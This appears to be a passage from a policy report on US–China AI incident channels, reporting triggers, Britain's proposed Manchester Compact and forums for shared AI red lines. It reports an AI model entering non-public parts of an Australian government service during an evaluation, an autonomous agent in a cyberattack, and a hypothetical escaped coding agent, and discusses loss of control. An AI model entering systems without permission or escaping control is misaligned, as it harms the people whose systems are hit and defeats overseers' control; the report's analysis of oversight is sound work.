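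Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, described a cyberattack on his company in July that involved an autonomous agent. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Traces would help governments apply a common definition, since two countries could examine the same record and compare their verdicts. But sharing them might show attackers how the agent got in and reveal a company's methods to its competitors.

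Reuters described the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Their most concrete response to the speakers' requests came that week during Xi's state visit to Washington, which began on the day of the briefing. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which met part of what the speakers had asked for, but between two countries instead of through the UN.

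### The Trump–Xi agreements

China's brief announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the leaders signed no formal AI agreement. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship.

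CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Researchers usually reserve that term for AI that far exceeds human abilities, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the White House announced the talks as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

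This difference could matter if, for example, an ordinary coding agent escaped from an American company and damaged a Chinese port's computers. An American official who uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI would think the channel covered the incident. A Chinese official who used the researchers' narrower meaning, which excludes ordinary coding agents, might not look there for a warning. Stating which systems the channel covers would solve this, whatever name the leaders preferred.

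### Why the channel needs an agreed trigger

A warning channel is most useful when both sides know what should trigger a warning. Without an agreed trigger, Chinese officials would not know how to interpret Washington's silence if attackers working through American servers shut down a Chinese hospital network. American officials might not know about the attack, might know that a company's model caused it but think it too minor to report, or might have ordered it themselves. Chinese officials might have only hours to choose a response. If both governments had promised to report every such incident, silence would at least mean that American officials did not know or were hiding something.

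EconoTimes summarises a similar argument that Christopher LaRoche made in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He pointed out that the two countries share no criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The Cold War contacts that LaRoche cites as a model developed in stages. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 without listing events that required a message. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could risk nuclear war. In 1988 they added advance notice of long-range missile launches. Both later agreements covered events that officials could recognise, and such events are harder to recognise with AI.

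OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. If the service had been Chinese, the wording of the trigger would have determined whether a warning was required.

| Possible trigger | Would this incident count? | Main weakness |
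|---|---|---|
| Deaths or large financial losses | No | The warning arrives after the damage |
| A model enters another country's systems without permission | Yes | Governments will not report their own spying, so some intrusions would stay secret |
| A model crosses a capability threshold in testing | Only if it had also reached the threshold | The two countries would need a common test |
| A model disobeys its instructions in any way | Yes, if the entry went against them | Officials would receive far too many warnings to read |

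Public health offers a way to combine several weak criteria. Under the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization's members revised in 2005, a government assesses an outbreak against four criteria: whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the outbreak meets any two, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

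Governments could require their AI officials to call the other country when an incident meets at least two of four conditions: the model acted outside its developer's control, it entered someone else's systems, people failed to stop it promptly, and it could harm the other country. The Australian incident would meet at least the second condition, and probably the first if nobody had told the model to enter those systems. Governments could also list a few events that always require notice, such as a model copying itself to computers that its developer does not control.

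The channel would also depend on domestic reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, so under that rule even the first government to learn of an escape could hear about it three days late. A promise to warn another country within 24 hours would have to start when the government found out, or governments would need to shorten the companies' deadline.

### Did the November talks define one?

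On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described what he expected from the next meeting between the US and China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later EconoTimes found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning. China's summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing before release.

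Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI but announced no trigger. Trump told NBC that the two countries wanted "at least minimum guardrails", and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting does not describe a specific safety mechanism either. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of the dialogue that the governments had planned for that month.

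The leaders came closer to a shared rule on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" in one place and only "major" operations in another. A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile might violate the first version but not the second.

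Competition limits how far the dialogue can go. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made aggressive joint action very difficult.

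This rivalry makes a capability threshold harder to agree on than an incident trigger. Reporting an escaped model would cause a government some embarrassment and perhaps reveal some technical information, but accepting a threshold could oblige it to delay the models that it hopes will keep it ahead. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

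Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States for 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and seek common global principles and standards (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). He argued that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China made it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

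On 30 November he gave the plan a name and some content. Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a government news release, sets out the four guardrails of a proposed Manchester Compact:

| Guardrail | What a common standard would have to define |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | How to test whether people can detect and stop a model's misbehaviour |
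| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | What counts as an incident, and how quickly to report it |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | What the experts may see and publish |
| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Which capabilities need restricted access |

The second column is an interpretation, since the guardrails contain no thresholds. They mostly name concerns, which is the level of agreement the Bletchley text reached. The compact's advantage over that text is that officials could check the second and third guardrails without deciding which models are dangerous. They could find out whether a company had reported an incident on time or had let independent experts in.

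Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister, that the guardrails would start a conversation in which "we are all talking the same language" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies. Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe. A standard for independent checks would therefore need to specify who decides what to redact. Otherwise, two companies could both claim to allow the checks while one hid most of the findings.

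Recent warnings explain the hurry. The day before the hearing, AISI, Britain's testing institute, had written to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also told MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise could reflect better detection or greater willingness to report.

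#### The standards due before Miami

The compact's usefulness for a common list depends largely on AISI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the institute was due to publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before the Miami meeting. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI had already promised an initial view that afternoon of the areas where the government wanted progress on technical standards (Narayan, 2026).

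AISI has tested American models, which gives it the experience to write a good first draft. It could propose a reporting format, rules for elicitation and a definition of an incident fairly quickly. It would have much less authority to choose a pass mark, because that choice determines which companies' models need restrictions, and most of those companies are American. Other governments would also have little time before Miami to discuss the proposals and test them themselves.

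#### American resistance

The G20 works by consensus and cannot compel its members, so the United States could keep the compact out of a leaders' declaration. Stanciuc reports that Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the Willing" for AI, 2026), a Greek report based on Politico's, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable as obstacles.

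The compact may still be easier for Washington to accept than earlier proposals. Burnham's four guardrails do not include a new regulator, which the administration told the G20 it opposed. He also borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump, and both the White House accord and the compact's third guardrail include outside auditors. Britain could therefore present part of the compact as a wider version of something American companies have already accepted. But Trump opposes global regulation as well as global bodies, and an American official could treat common standards as either.

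In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China to take part. That need is a strong objection to a coalition of the willing. Britain, Japan, Canada and France have already signed the Paris Declaration, so a compact among them would add few developers and put little pressure on other countries.

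Companies have been easier to recruit than governments. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI have agreed to ten Dumfries House Principles on a "human-centred approach" to AI. King Charles had invited companies and others to talks in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the text. Companies had already made public promises in Seoul, New Delhi, Paris, Washington and Britain, and one shared test would do more for comparability than another set of broad principles does.

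### Comparing the forums

A forum that maintains a common list needs member countries with frontier developers, people who can test models for the listed capabilities, and a way to revise entries as models improve. No existing forum has all three.

| Forum | United States and China | Technical expertise | Speed | How it could update a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Both endorsed the New Delhi text | Depends on the host | A meeting every 6 to 12 months until 2026 | At the next meeting, if the host wants to |
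| G20 | Both are members | Little of its own | Leaders normally meet once a year | Through each year's presidency, without a permanent secretariat |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The Dialogue is open to both, but the United States voted against the panel's members | High on the panel | A yearly report and meeting | The panel can update evidence but does not prescribe policy |
| International Network | Only the United States | High, with experience of joint tests | Months | Members can revise shared methods |
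| International standards bodies | Both, through national bodies | High, much of it from companies | Often about three years per standard | Formal revision |
| US–China dialogue | Only these two | Depends on whom they send | Potentially days | The two governments agree on a change |
| Scientists' dialogues (IDAIS) | Researchers from both | High | Days, once the scientists meet | A new statement, without official authority |

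Summits and the G20 are best suited to giving a list political support. The G20 includes all five governments compared earlier, while the summits also invite countries outside it. Neither should draft technical entries, because a new host can drop its predecessor's plans, as France did with the Seoul thresholds, and leaders cannot usefully negotiate how many tokens to allow in a test.

The UN has the broadest membership. In 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts, which Bengio co-chairs, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could help countries without testing institutes judge the evidence. But its reports are meant to be non-prescriptive, so, like Bengio's earlier report, they cannot set the level of risk that counts as unacceptable. Both bodies also exclude military AI. The United States voted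 against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it is unlikely to accept a threshold at the UN.

The International Network is the strongest candidate for the technical work. Its members already test models together, and the United States can take part without creating a new body. China's absence is the main problem, and full membership might be hard to arrange while Washington restricts chip sales and alleges that Chinese models have been used in cyberattacks. The network could begin by publishing a harmless test that Chinese institutes can run on their own models. Testers elsewhere could run the same test on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download and compare the scores.

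Standards bodies could turn a mature test into a stable written standard. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have a joint committee on AI in which American and Chinese national bodies both take part. These organizations are well suited to definitions that should change slowly, such as what counts as an "attempt" or an "incident". But their three-year process is too slow for setting pass marks, since models can master a new test within months.

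Scientists have already written the most specific list with both Chinese and Western signatories. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced a statement of red lines, whose signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. They said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, seek power improperly, or deceive its creators about its ability to cross these lines. The statement covers all four capabilities that come up most often in AI policy, including automated AI research.

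The red lines still do not specify measurements, such as a test for improper power-seeking or the size of financial loss that makes a cyberattack serious. The scientists could agree partly because they were not responsible for a company or an army. But their text gives officials wording that experts from both countries have accepted, which the Seoul ministers' statement does not.

### How the forums could work together

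The most workable arrangement would use several forums. The United States and China would agree on an incident trigger in their bilateral dialogue, where they already have a mandate. The International Network would write the tests, and Chinese institutes would run them in parallel. The G20 would endorse a short list of subjects and ask the network to update the details, so leaders would not have to reopen the text whenever a model improved.

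In a hypothetical update, AISI proposes a harder cyber test on 1 March because every leading model passes the old one. Three institutes, one of them Chinese, run the test and publish their scores by 1 April. Governments then have 30 days to object, and the test takes effect on 1 May for those that have not. The process takes two months, whereas the Novichok amendment to the chemical schedules took 600 days. An objecting government would be exempt from the new entry but, unlike Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement, could not block it for the others. The United States could still exempt itself from the entries that mattered most, but its refusals would be public.

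Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent described, would be a cautious start. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thought cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, although distrust could hinder even that. Cyber tests are more sensitive than they look, because a test based on real flaws reveals to the other side which flaws a country knows about. An invented network with planted weaknesses would be safer to share, though easier for models than a real one.

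A serious incident could change what governments are willing to sign. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, 2026), also from Chatham House, recommends preparing treaty frameworks, modular agreements and red lines in advance so that leaders can adopt them quickly in a crisis. The advice fits the nuclear record, where inspectors waited years for numbers after diplomats had agreed on the words. Leaders who adopt a list in the week after an attack will tend to choose entries that match that attack. If a draft already covers biological weapons and loss of control, they will be less likely to leave these out after a cyberattack.
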